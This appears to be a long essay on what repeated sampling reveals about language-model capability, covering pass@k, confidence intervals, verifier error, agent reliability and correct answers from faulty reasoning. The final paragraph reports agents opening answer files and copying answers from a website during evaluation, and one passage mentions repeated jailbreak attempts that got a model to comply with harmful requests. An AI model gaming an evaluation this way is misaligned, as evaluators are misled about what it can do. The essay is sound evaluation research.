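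The test for trying is also difficult to apply to an unsolved problem. Suppose the model proves an open conjecture on attempt 612. To make a relevant change, we would have to replace the conjecture with another, and nobody knows whether that one is false, trivial or just as hard. To make an irrelevant change, we could reword the conjecture, but if the success probability is still 0.001, we would need about 3,000 new samples for a 95% chance of seeing another proof. They admit that for very specific abilities any change to the input may be a relevant one, which would leave no irrelevant changes to test. They also list novel mathematical discovery among the abilities that may never suit a ready-made test.

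Reading the proof gives us better evidence. If the proof uses the conjecture's assumptions at the steps that need them, it would fail if those assumptions changed, which is the kind of sensitivity we are testing for. If the problem was open, we can also rule out the most common kind of coincidence, because the model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written.

The authors grant that in one sense, which they call the circumstantial reading of "can", a model can do whatever it has just done. They accept that this reading is often natural and may matter when someone decides where to use a model, but they set it aside for evaluation because it implies that UNIFORM can do whatever it happens to do. A mathematician who needs only one proof of a conjecture, however, wants little more from the model than ability in this sense, though it doesn't tell her whether to bring the model the next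 conjecture.

### A curve instead of a verdict

Some recent accounts avoid the threshold by not asking for a yes or no. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare a capability to the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and we measure fragility by finding out how hard. For a capability, the counterpart of force is the difficulty of the task, such as the number of steps in a calculation or the number of digits. The measurement is a curve:

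$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

This is the probability of the behaviour $v$, here a correct answer, given the features $\pi$ of the task and the features $\theta$ of the system. The tester has to define difficulty beforehand and independently of the results, because otherwise "difficult" would mean only "what this model gets wrong".

They jokingly compare testers who report only an average score to someone who tries to find out how hot a cup of tea is by dipping eight things into it, including a piece of chocolate, several tubes of unknown liquid and a hand. Five of the eight react, so the person concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%.

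On this view, sampling one question a thousand times gives a single point on the curve, which has to be interpreted alongside the other points. Suppose a model gets each step of a long calculation right 90% of the time. It will complete ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time and 66 steps about 0.1% of the time. A model that can't do arithmetic and guesses among a thousand possible answers will also be right 0.1% of the time on the 66-step calculation, but it will do no better on the ten-step one.

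This condition seems to separate rare competence from luck without anyone having to classify the failures. Its weakness is the difficulty scale. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features make problems hard for language models, and there is no obvious equivalent of the number of steps for a problem that needs one clever idea.

They treat how often a model tries as a separate property, propensity, which varies with incentives rather than difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds that more capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The division suits a model that refuses, but not the geometry problem, where the model starts with coordinates because it has missed the idea. Calling this a weak propensity to use reflections would hide an inability.

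Two other papers from 2026 define capability by how often a model succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) is closer to our example because it classifies individual questions by their success probability. Some questions are practically impossible for the model, others reach a threshold $\delta$ that marks reliable solving, and the rest lie between. The threshold is meant to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". One success in a thousand would put our problem in the middle group for any ordinary $\delta$. But a threshold can't exclude guesses by itself, as Kirley's die game illustrates.

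*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead looks for a consistent pattern over groups of similar test questions. It treats a single failure as weak evidence because the cause may be unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a program that misreads the answer. Single successes deserve similar caution, because a careless checker can accept a wrong proof.

### Looking inside the model

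Voudouris and colleagues hold that a capability must have a causal basis in the system, but testers needn't know the mechanism, just as we can find how much force breaks a glass without understanding glass. Other philosophers locate competence in the mechanism itself. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats competence as the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, so test scores neither establish nor disprove it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, and proposes this knowledge as an internal structure that causally explains what a model does.

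For a sampled model, this means that whatever structure produced the proof on attempt 612 was also there on the 999 attempts that failed.

Testers can get some of this evidence without taking the model apart. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that a model which can't answer in the format a test requires may still show competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative answers. We could likewise feed the successful proof back in and read off the probability of each token. Suppose the model was nearly certain of every token except two, which had a 3% chance each. The proof then had a probability of

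$$0.03 \times 0.03 = 0.0009$$

and its rarity comes from two choices. If instead each of the 500 tokens had a probability of 98.6%, the product is again about 0.0009, but the risk was spread evenly over the whole text. A hint at two places would make the proof nearly certain in the one case and hardly help in the other. (Either figure is for this exact text, and other valid proofs would add to $p$.)

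Token probabilities don't show why the model gave those tokens high probability, and a memorised proof would also have high token probabilities. Finding the cause requires tracing the model's computation, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a computation identified this way may be only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. That is a realistic worry, since *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as using quite different mechanisms in parallel. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Our example has a fixed input, but writing a long proof is not a narrow task.

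Finding a mechanism would not make the behavioural test unnecessary. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that research on the inside of models has to rest on evidence of what they do. Researchers who call a circuit in a model an adder have to show that its output follows the sum when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes.

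## What a count of successes can show

Testers who can't trace a model's computation can still ask how often luck alone would produce the successes they counted. To answer, they need to know how precisely the count estimates the success probability $p$, and how often someone with no relevant competence would succeed.

### One success in 1,000, and none

One correct answer in 1,000 suggests a $p$ of about 0.001, but many other values would often give the same count. The standard way to state this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which excludes values of $p$ that would make the count too surprising. If $p$ were above 0.56%, the model would get at most one answer right in 1,000 less than 2.5% of the time. If $p$ were below about 0.0025%, it would get at least one right less than 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from one correct answer in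 about 40,000 attempts to one in about 180.

Now suppose that all 1,000 attempts fail. The usual upper limit for $p$ is the value at which $n$ failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 1,000 failures, it gives an upper limit on $p$ of about 0.3%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels, and at 99% the limit rises to about 0.46%. The ranges for one success and for none overlap so much that a tester learns little more about $p$ from seeing one success than from seeing none.

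Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing none doesn't show that a drug can't cause them, and recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. The same questions apply when a developer reports that a model failed 1,000 times to write a program that breaks into a network. That result is compatible with a $p$ of 0.1%, and at that rate an intruder who can test programs privately would need about 1,000 attempts. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the developer would need about three million failures in a row.

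A count also misleads if researchers choose which count to report after seeing the results. If $p$ is one in a million for each of 1,000 unsolved problems, and researchers sample a model 1,000 times on each, they can expect one success in total. If they report only the problem with the success, readers will see one correct answer in 1,000 samples and estimate a $p$ that is 1,000 times too high. A fresh set of samples on that problem would expose the mistake.

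### The chance of guessing right

Even if we knew $p$ exactly, we couldn't tell from it whether the model knows anything about the problem. To judge that, we have to calculate how many successes we would expect if the model were succeeding only by luck.

On the problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing produces exactly one success in 1,000 tries 37% of the time and at least one 63% of the time, so the model's single success is no reason to think it did more than guess. Five successes would be evidence that it did, because blind guessing produces five or more in 1,000 tries only about 0.4% of the time.

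If the model's one success is instead a valid proof 200 tokens long, the chance of drawing that text blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000^{200}} \approx 10^{-940}$$

and about $10^{-937}$ over 1,000 tries. Other proofs would be valid too, but blind drawing would match the model's rate only if one in every thousand possible 200-token texts proved the theorem.

The enormous exponent rules out only blind luck, though. Nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so a program that wrote fluent mathematical English but could not solve the problem would still be hundreds of powers of ten more likely to produce the proof than drawing tokens at random. When luck is this improbable, more ordinary explanations become more likely by comparison, such as a copy of the proof in the training text or an error by whoever checked it.

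Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has a standard correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains the reasoning behind it. Assume that an examinee either knows the answer or picks blindly. With four choices, blind picking gives one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the examiner takes off one point for every three wrong answers. In general, the corrected score is

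$$FS = R - \frac{W}{C-1}$$

where $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $C$ the number of choices. Questions left blank count as neither right nor wrong. In one of Frary's examples, an examinee gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a test with five choices for each. The formula assumes that she guessed blindly on 15 questions and got three of them right, so her score falls to 22.

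We can treat the thousand samples as a thousand questions. If the answer is a number from 0 to 999, $C$ is 1,000, and the corrected score for one success is $1 - 999/999 = 0$. For the 200-token proof, $C$ is about $10^{940}$, so the deduction is negligible and the score stays at 1.

Frary calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer because the corrected scores don't show what examinees would have scored without guessing. The formula is right only on average. *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* points out that some examinees guess more successfully than others, and that the number of lucky guesses should follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The correction doesn't lower an exceptionally lucky examinee's standing relative to the others.

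The *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists partial knowledge among the factors that weaken the formula's mathematical model. An examinee who can rule out one of four choices on 15 questions, and guesses among the other three, gains one and two-thirds points on average even after the correction. A language model might work out that the answer to the number problem is a multiple of 25, which leaves 40 candidates. If it guessed among them, it would be right about 25 times in 1,000. That is much too often for blind guessing and shows some understanding of the problem, but the model still hasn't solved it.

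### At least one, or all

Evaluators who take several samples per question often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, or pass^k, the chance that all $k$ are. If the samples are independent, both follow directly from $p$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

| Success probability $p$ | pass@8 | pass^8 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
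| 0.001 | 0.8% | practically 0 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | practically 100% | 43% | practically 100% |
| 0.99 | practically 100% | 92% | practically 100% |

A model that is right half the time will almost certainly be right at least once in eight attempts, while a model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight right less than half the time. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to be right with every customer. They consider pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suited to finding solutions in fields such as programming, where good tests exist.

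In practice nobody knows $p$, so evaluators estimate these figures from $c$ correct answers in $n$ samples. The usual estimate of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested models on short programming problems:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked at random from the $n$ that the evaluators drew, are all wrong. For pass^k, Yao and colleagues use the chance that all $k$ are right, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Chen and colleagues advise against simply putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$, because that estimate is wrong on average. (It comes out too low.)

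The recommended estimate can still be badly off when successes are rare. With one correct answer in 1,000 samples, it gives a pass@100 of 10%, which is reasonable, but a pass@1,000 of 100%, because selecting 1,000 of the 1,000 samples always includes the correct one. If $p$ is really 0.001, the pass@1,000 estimate will be 100% in 63% of 1,000-sample experiments and zero in the rest. The estimates average to the true value of 63%, but no single experiment comes close to it. For this reason $n$ should be large relative to $k$, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists as one of the estimate's two assumptions. The other is that the samples are independent draws from the same prompt.

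As $k$ grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any $p$ above zero, and pass^k approaches zero for any $p$ below 1. In the limit they become the possibility account and Brown's account, neither of which distinguishes one real model from another. For a finite $k$, setting a minimum for either figure sets a minimum for $p$. A minimum pass@1,000 of 50% corresponds to a minimum $p$ of about 0.0007, and a minimum pass^8 of 50% corresponds to about 0.92. So on a single question these figures give no information beyond $p$, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) observes of pass@k.

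Pass@k and pass^k are more informative as averages over many questions. For example, they distinguish two models that both score 50% on a single attempt. One always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 50%. The other has an even chance on every question, so its pass@8 is 99.6% and its pass^8 is 0.4%.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) takes a large gap between the two figures as a sign that a model can complete a task sometimes but not consistently, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets it similarly. A small gap is harder to interpret. For our model with a $p$ of 0.001, pass@8 is 0.8% and pass^8 is practically zero, so the gap is less than one percentage point even though every success depends on a very lucky draw.

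The formulas fail if the attempts share a hidden condition. For example, a bug might reuse one seed for all eight attempts. The eight answers would then be identical, and pass@8 and pass^8 would both equal $p$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared condition can raise pass^k above $p^k$ but never lower it, and recommends investigating a large difference before treating the attempts as independent.

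### Finding the right answer

A question counts as solved under pass@k if a correct answer appears among the $k$ samples, whether or not the user could find it. Chen and colleagues compare this to letting an oracle that knows the tests in advance pick the best sample. A programmer using a model to complete a line of code has no such oracle and wants to see only one suggestion.

If each try has a probability $p$ of 0.001 of being correct, 1,000 tries produce at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and about 4,600 tries produce one 99% of the time. The user still needs a way to check the answers, because one picked at random from the 4,600 is right only 0.1% of the time. A majority vote won't help, since the correct answer turns up about once in a thousand samples and any mistake that occurs more often will get more votes.

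Most checkers make mistakes, and when correct answers are rare, even a small error rate matters a great deal. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. In 100,000 samples, we'd expect 100 correct answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 100 correct answers and about 999 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time:

$$\frac{100}{100 + 999} \approx 0.09$$

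More samples don't improve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws $N$ samples and submits one of the accepted answers at random. If $a$ is the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that the checker accepts it at all, the system submits a correct answer with probability

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

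The part in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one sample. It approaches 1 as $N$ grows, while $a/s$ stays the same. In our example, $S_N$ is about 6% after 100 samples and 9% after 1,000, and it would still be 9% after a million. For accepted answers to be right 99% of the time, the checker would have to accept only about one in every 100,000 wrong answers.

Checking every answer twice would help a lot if the two checks made independent mistakes. Only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, and about 91% of accepted answers would be right. But if the same wrong answers fool the checker each time, the second check changes nothing. Iyengar found that language models judging mathematics answers often accepted the same wrong ones. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

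A checker's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. On a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that basic tests accepted 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o, a strong model of 2024, but only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker one. The 1% in our example would therefore have to be measured on this model's own wrong answers, because a figure from another model's could be far off.

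Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, compare a weak model that has a checker with a strong model that gets one attempt. If the strong model is right more often than the weak model's *accepted* answers are, the weak model can't catch up, however many samples it draws. On two sets of programming problems, they kept the programs that passed the original tests and ran them on much more thorough tests. The weaker models' programs failed these more often, and several models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. (This is compatible with Iyengar's finding, because the weaker models wrote so many more wrong programs that wrong ones made up a larger share of those that passed.)

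A wrong answer that passes the check may also do more harm than a correct one does good, for example if it is a program with a hidden security flaw. With our 1% checker, about ten wrong answers pass for every correct one, so running the system is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the benefit of a correct one. Otherwise it is best to make no attempts, as Stroebl and colleagues conclude for weak models when mistakes are harmful enough. Running the system can still be worthwhile if a person is willing to read the accepted answers. The checker reduces 1,000 proofs to about 11, and a mathematician who reads all 11 has a good chance of finding a valid one.

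Rejecting correct answers is a much milder fault. A program that verifies proofs line by line never accepts an invalid one but may reject a valid one that takes too long to check. If it rejected half of the valid proofs, the mathematician would need about 9,200 samples instead of 4,600 for a 99% chance of success.

### The model and the system

The mathematician's whole arrangement consists of the model, a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs and a budget of 4,600 samples per problem. Its probability of solving this problem is the model's pass@4,600, which is 99%. By any ordinary standard, it can reliably solve the problem, although the model alone can't. It is better in one respect than a model that is right 99% of the time, because when it fails, the mathematician gets no proof, while that model would give her a wrong one.

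To see how much of this ability comes from the model, we can replace the model and leave the checker and the budget alone.

| Task | Source of the answers | Chance of success in 4,600 checked tries |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 999 | The model, with a $p$ of 0.001 | 99% |
| A number from 0 to 999 | A program that picks numbers blindly | 99% |
| A number from 0 to 999 | A program that counts up from 0 | 100%, within 1,000 tries |
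| A 200-token proof | The model, with a $p$ of 0.001 | 99% |
| A 200-token proof | A program that draws tokens blindly, like UNIFORM | About 1 in $10^{936}$ |

Success on the number problem comes from the checker and the budget. Anyone who can test whether a number is the answer can find it by counting, and using the model only makes the search less certain. Similarly, a blind guesser with a perfect checker and 16 tries will get a four-way multiple-choice question right 99% of the time. If the checker is an answer key, the search produces no new information, because the answer was already in the key.

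On the proof problem, nearly all of the credit belongs to the model. The search for a given 200-token text covers about $10^{940}$ possibilities, and the model cuts the expected number of tries to about $10^3$. Repeated sampling covers the remaining factor of a thousand, but it is useful only because the checker can identify a correct proof. Without the checker, the user would have an answer that is right once in a thousand times.

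This division of credit depends on what we compare the model with. Comparing it with blind drawing gives it credit for knowing English as well as mathematics. A fairer comparison would be with a weaker language model that also writes fluent proofs. If the weaker model solved the problem once in 2,000 samples, the original model would only have halved the search, and most of the credit would go to knowledge that both models have. If the weaker model failed in 100,000 samples, the rule of three would put its $p$ below about 0.003%, so the original model would have cut the search by a factor of more than 30.

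## Experiments that sample the same question many times

Researchers have run experiments like our imagined one on real models, often with more samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same prompt up to 10,000 times. The title alludes to the idea that monkeys hitting keys at random would eventually type out Shakespeare. Brown and colleagues accept the point that UNIFORM illustrates: with unlimited samples, any model that gives every text some probability would solve every problem. They wanted to know how many problems a model solves within a number of samples that somebody might pay for.

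### Ten thousand attempts

"Large Language Monkeys" used five kinds of task: grade-school word problems, harder mathematics problems, theorems to prove in Lean (a language in which a program can check every step), programming contests, and repairs to real software. For each, it measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solved, which is pass@k averaged over the problems.

Coverage kept growing with the number of samples, often by a similar amount for each tenfold increase. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. Over the same range, Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on the harder mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% within 250, while the best system at the time repaired 43% with one attempt.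 All these models are now obsolete, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

The mathematics figures also need caution because Brown and colleagues counted a sample as correct if its final answer matched the answer key, regardless of the reasoning before it. A program that guessed whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would hit any given answer in that range within 10,000 tries more than 99.99% of the time, so some of Pythia-160M's 57% is probably guessing. Random guessing is very unlikely to produce a working program, and every Pythia model scored zero on the programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B's 7.1% on those contests is therefore much better evidence of rare competence.

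The checkers in the programming tasks also had faults. Of the 122 contest problems that came with known correct solutions in the right programming language, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. For 11.3% of the software repairs, running the tests twice on the same program could give different results, so some of the luck in a measured success rate comes from the tests.

Selecting a correct sample was much harder than generating one. On the harder mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem without access to the correct answers, using majority vote and a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

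### Where the power law comes from

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$. Each attempt multiplies this chance by the same factor, so it falls exponentially. But average results over many problems improve much more slowly, following a power law in which every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the remaining shortfall by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

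This happens because a set of problems usually includes some with a very small $p$. Suppose 160 problems fall into five groups, with $p$ ten times smaller in each group than in the one before. The table shows how many we would expect to remain unsolved.

| Success probability $p$ | Problems | Unsolved after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
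| 0.01 | 40 | 36 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| All | 160 | 104 | 53 | 26 | 13 |

Within each row, the number drops sharply once there are enough attempts for that group. The bottom row only about halves each time, from 104 to 53 to 26 to 13, because the number for one group starts to fall just as the number for the previous group finishes falling.

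Schaeffer and colleagues state the law for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the unsolved share once most problems have been solved:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

They prove that, under mild conditions, this holds for large $k$ exactly when the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$. In our mixture $b$ is about 0.3, since $10^{-0.3}$ is about one half. They then checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems that Pythia models had attempted, and on 159 harmful requests with which researchers had repeatedly tried to trick newer models into complying. On each single problem or request, the shortfall fell exponentially, as predicted. The average for one model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law. That model complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no group of very hard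 requests to slow the fall of the average. Our mixture would also depart from the power law after some 100,000 attempts, when the unsolved problems in its last group begin to run out.

The distribution of $p$ gives no reason to prefer any one threshold for counting a model as able to solve a problem. If ability requires a $p$ of at least 0.05, the model in the table can solve 80 of the 160 problems. With a threshold of 0.005 it can solve 120, and with 0.0005 it can solve 140. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues avoid the word "coverage" because it implies that a model either has or hasn't solved each problem after $k$ attempts.

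People can still draw a line for a particular purpose. The mathematician with a proof checker and 4,600 samples has good reason to draw hers near a success probability of 0.001. A power law also describes only the hardest problems. A model might answer half of its questions correctly almost every time and the rest less than once in a hundred tries, and the line would then naturally fall between the two groups. Many models in these experiments were weak, with success probabilities that often reached no higher than 0.01 or 0.1, so we can't tell from these results whether stronger models have such a gap.

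Sampling also can't measure very small success rates. After 10,000 attempts per problem, about 13 problems in our mixture would remain unsolved, and a tester couldn't tell those with a $p$ of 0.0001 from those with a $p$ ten or a million times smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues partly get around this by fitting a smooth distribution to the rates they can measure and requiring it to put the right number of problems below the smallest measurable rate. On artificial data, this method estimated the exponent $b$ with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method. It forecasts how many more problems will be solved with more attempts, but not which ones.

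### Agents that sometimes finish the job

An agent is a language model that is connected to tools such as databases or a web browser and takes many steps to finish a task. Agent runs are long and expensive, so researchers usually repeat each task only five or ten times.

In the τ-bench experiments of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o acted as a customer-service agent for an online shop. It completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it completed some tasks every time and many others only occasionally. The figure doesn't isolate luck, because although the agent's temperature was zero, a second model played the customer at a temperature of 1, and the agent faced a slightly different conversation on each run.

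In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models at a temperature of 1, with five attempts at each of 467 tasks. The tasks involved calls to web services, and these calls often depended on one another. (The authors work for Postman, a company that sells software for such calls.) Every model solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once. The share that a model solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, whereas chance alone would spread identical models over only about seven points. By the standard of the possibility account, these 19 models have nearly the same abilities, but the reliability condition separates them widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the most tasks at least once, but it ranked in the middle of the group for how far its score fell when all five attempts had to succeed.

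Wan and colleagues also tested the common practice of predicting success on a long task by multiplying the success rates of its steps. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single subtasks, so the prediction for a chain of 20 is $0.949^{20}$, or about 35%, but it completed 72.7% of such chains. One reason is that the graders didn't check every intermediate step. The other, they suggest, is that a model that does well on the early parts of a job tends to do well on the later parts, so its failures cluster. Such clustering weakens any estimate of a rare success that assumes independent errors, including our 66-step calculation in which a model gets each step right 90% of the time.

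Wan and colleagues examined 219 failures on the 20-part chains, excluding groups of tasks that no model had solved. In 169 of them, the agent put the data into the correct final state, and its only mistake was in how it reported the answer. These failures look more like Bill's darts near the bullseye than Frankie's swings, although 167 of the 169 came from two of the artificial settings.

Smaller studies of repeated runs also find many tasks that a model passes in some runs and fails in others. The coding-agent study *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of less than one point across the five runs. The researchers deliberately chose a model that was likely to show mixed results. In *A Trust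 Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

The broadest comparison comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

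$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

A task's outcome consistency is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four of five agree, and 0 if they split evenly. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Overall reliability scores, which also cover factors such as how well agents handle reworded prompts, had improved only a little after two years of new models. The Princeton team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average outcome consistencies from 0.55 to 0.87.

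High outcome consistency doesn't mean reliable success. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.829. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 20.5% and 0.761 for a 2024 model, whose consistency came mostly from failing the same tasks every time. Since each task can lower the sum of the consistency scores by at most one, GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on at least five of the 26 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku on at least seven.

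Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so the variation in those models came from tiny differences in computation, such as rounding that depends on what else the server is processing, rather than from random drawing. In a long job, one different word early on can lead to a different series of actions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that, in 60,000 runs on software repairs, scores from a single run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked, and they still varied at a temperature of zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), this experiment implies that researchers need about 9 runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

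### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Repeated runs show how often a model succeeds and how its success rate varies across problems, but they don't show why a particular attempt succeeded. The most direct way to find out is to read the successful attempts and check whether the reasoning supports the answer.

Brown and colleagues did this by hand for 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to grade-school problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers to competition-level problems. Mahdavi and colleagues analysed 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, as reported in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues chose 32 questions on which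 a small model had reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning, and gave them to that year's leading models.

| Questions | Model | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96 of 102 (94%) |
| Those it gets right at most 10% of the time | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Competition-level problems | Models trained on final answers | 58 of 117 (50%) |
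| International Olympiad problems among these | Models trained on final answers | 0 of 13 |
| Olympiad shortlist problems | o1 | 12.5% |
| Olympiad shortlist problems | o3-mini | 14.3% |
| Olympiad shortlist problems | o1-mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 | 0% |
| 32 questions chosen to invite faulty reasoning | GPT-5 | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| 32 questions chosen to invite faulty reasoning | o4-mini | 13 of 25 (52%) |

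The first row leaves out three answers to a problem whose official answer was wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was counted as solving it only because its mistake happened to match the one in the answer key. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts.

When the model seldom got a grade-school problem right, its correct answers usually contained valid reasoning, which suggests rare competence rather than luck, though the evidence in the second row is only 12 answers to four problems. On olympiad problems the opposite seems true, and most correct answers came without a sound argument. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the standard for a sound solution also changes. A grade-school solution is sound if the arithmetic follows, while an olympiad solution usually has to prove that its answer works in every case and that no other answer does.

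A model can also reach a right answer through unsound reasoning without being lucky. Mang and colleagues sorted the faults in one small model's solutions with correct answers into six kinds. In 21 of the 131 faults, the model had checked a few cases, seen a pattern and declared it true for all numbers. By Kirley's test this is not a fluke, because trying small cases is a sensible way to find an answer, even though it proves nothing. Another 22 were coincidences, as when someone simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and correctly gets 1/4. A further 21 were what they call miracle steps, where the right answer suddenly appears after muddled reasoning that doesn't lead to it. Only the coincidences are clearly flukes, and the miracle steps need another explanation.

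Sampling a question more times makes lucky success more likely. Mang and colleagues gave the same small model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Judged by final answers, the model solved about 58% of the problems at least once. Blind guessing would have solved about 64%, so this result is no evidence of mathematical competence. When they also required sound reasoning, the model solved 26.7%, and that figure had almost stopped rising after about 64 attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers with flawed reasoning across many models, problem sets and sampling methods.

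To find out where the miracle steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any written reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. On a competition with 1,000 possible answers, 64 blind guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many of the answers during training and gave them when its working failed. It may also have been able to estimate the rough size of the answer, which would rule out some of the choices.

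An agent can also simply look up the right answer. While preparing their final results, the Princeton team found that the files for each general-assistant task included the correct answer, in a folder that the agent could open. They also found many runs in which an agent went straight to a website that held a copy of the answers. An agent that looks up the answer every time would have a perfect pass^5, and only a record of its actions would show that it had done so.

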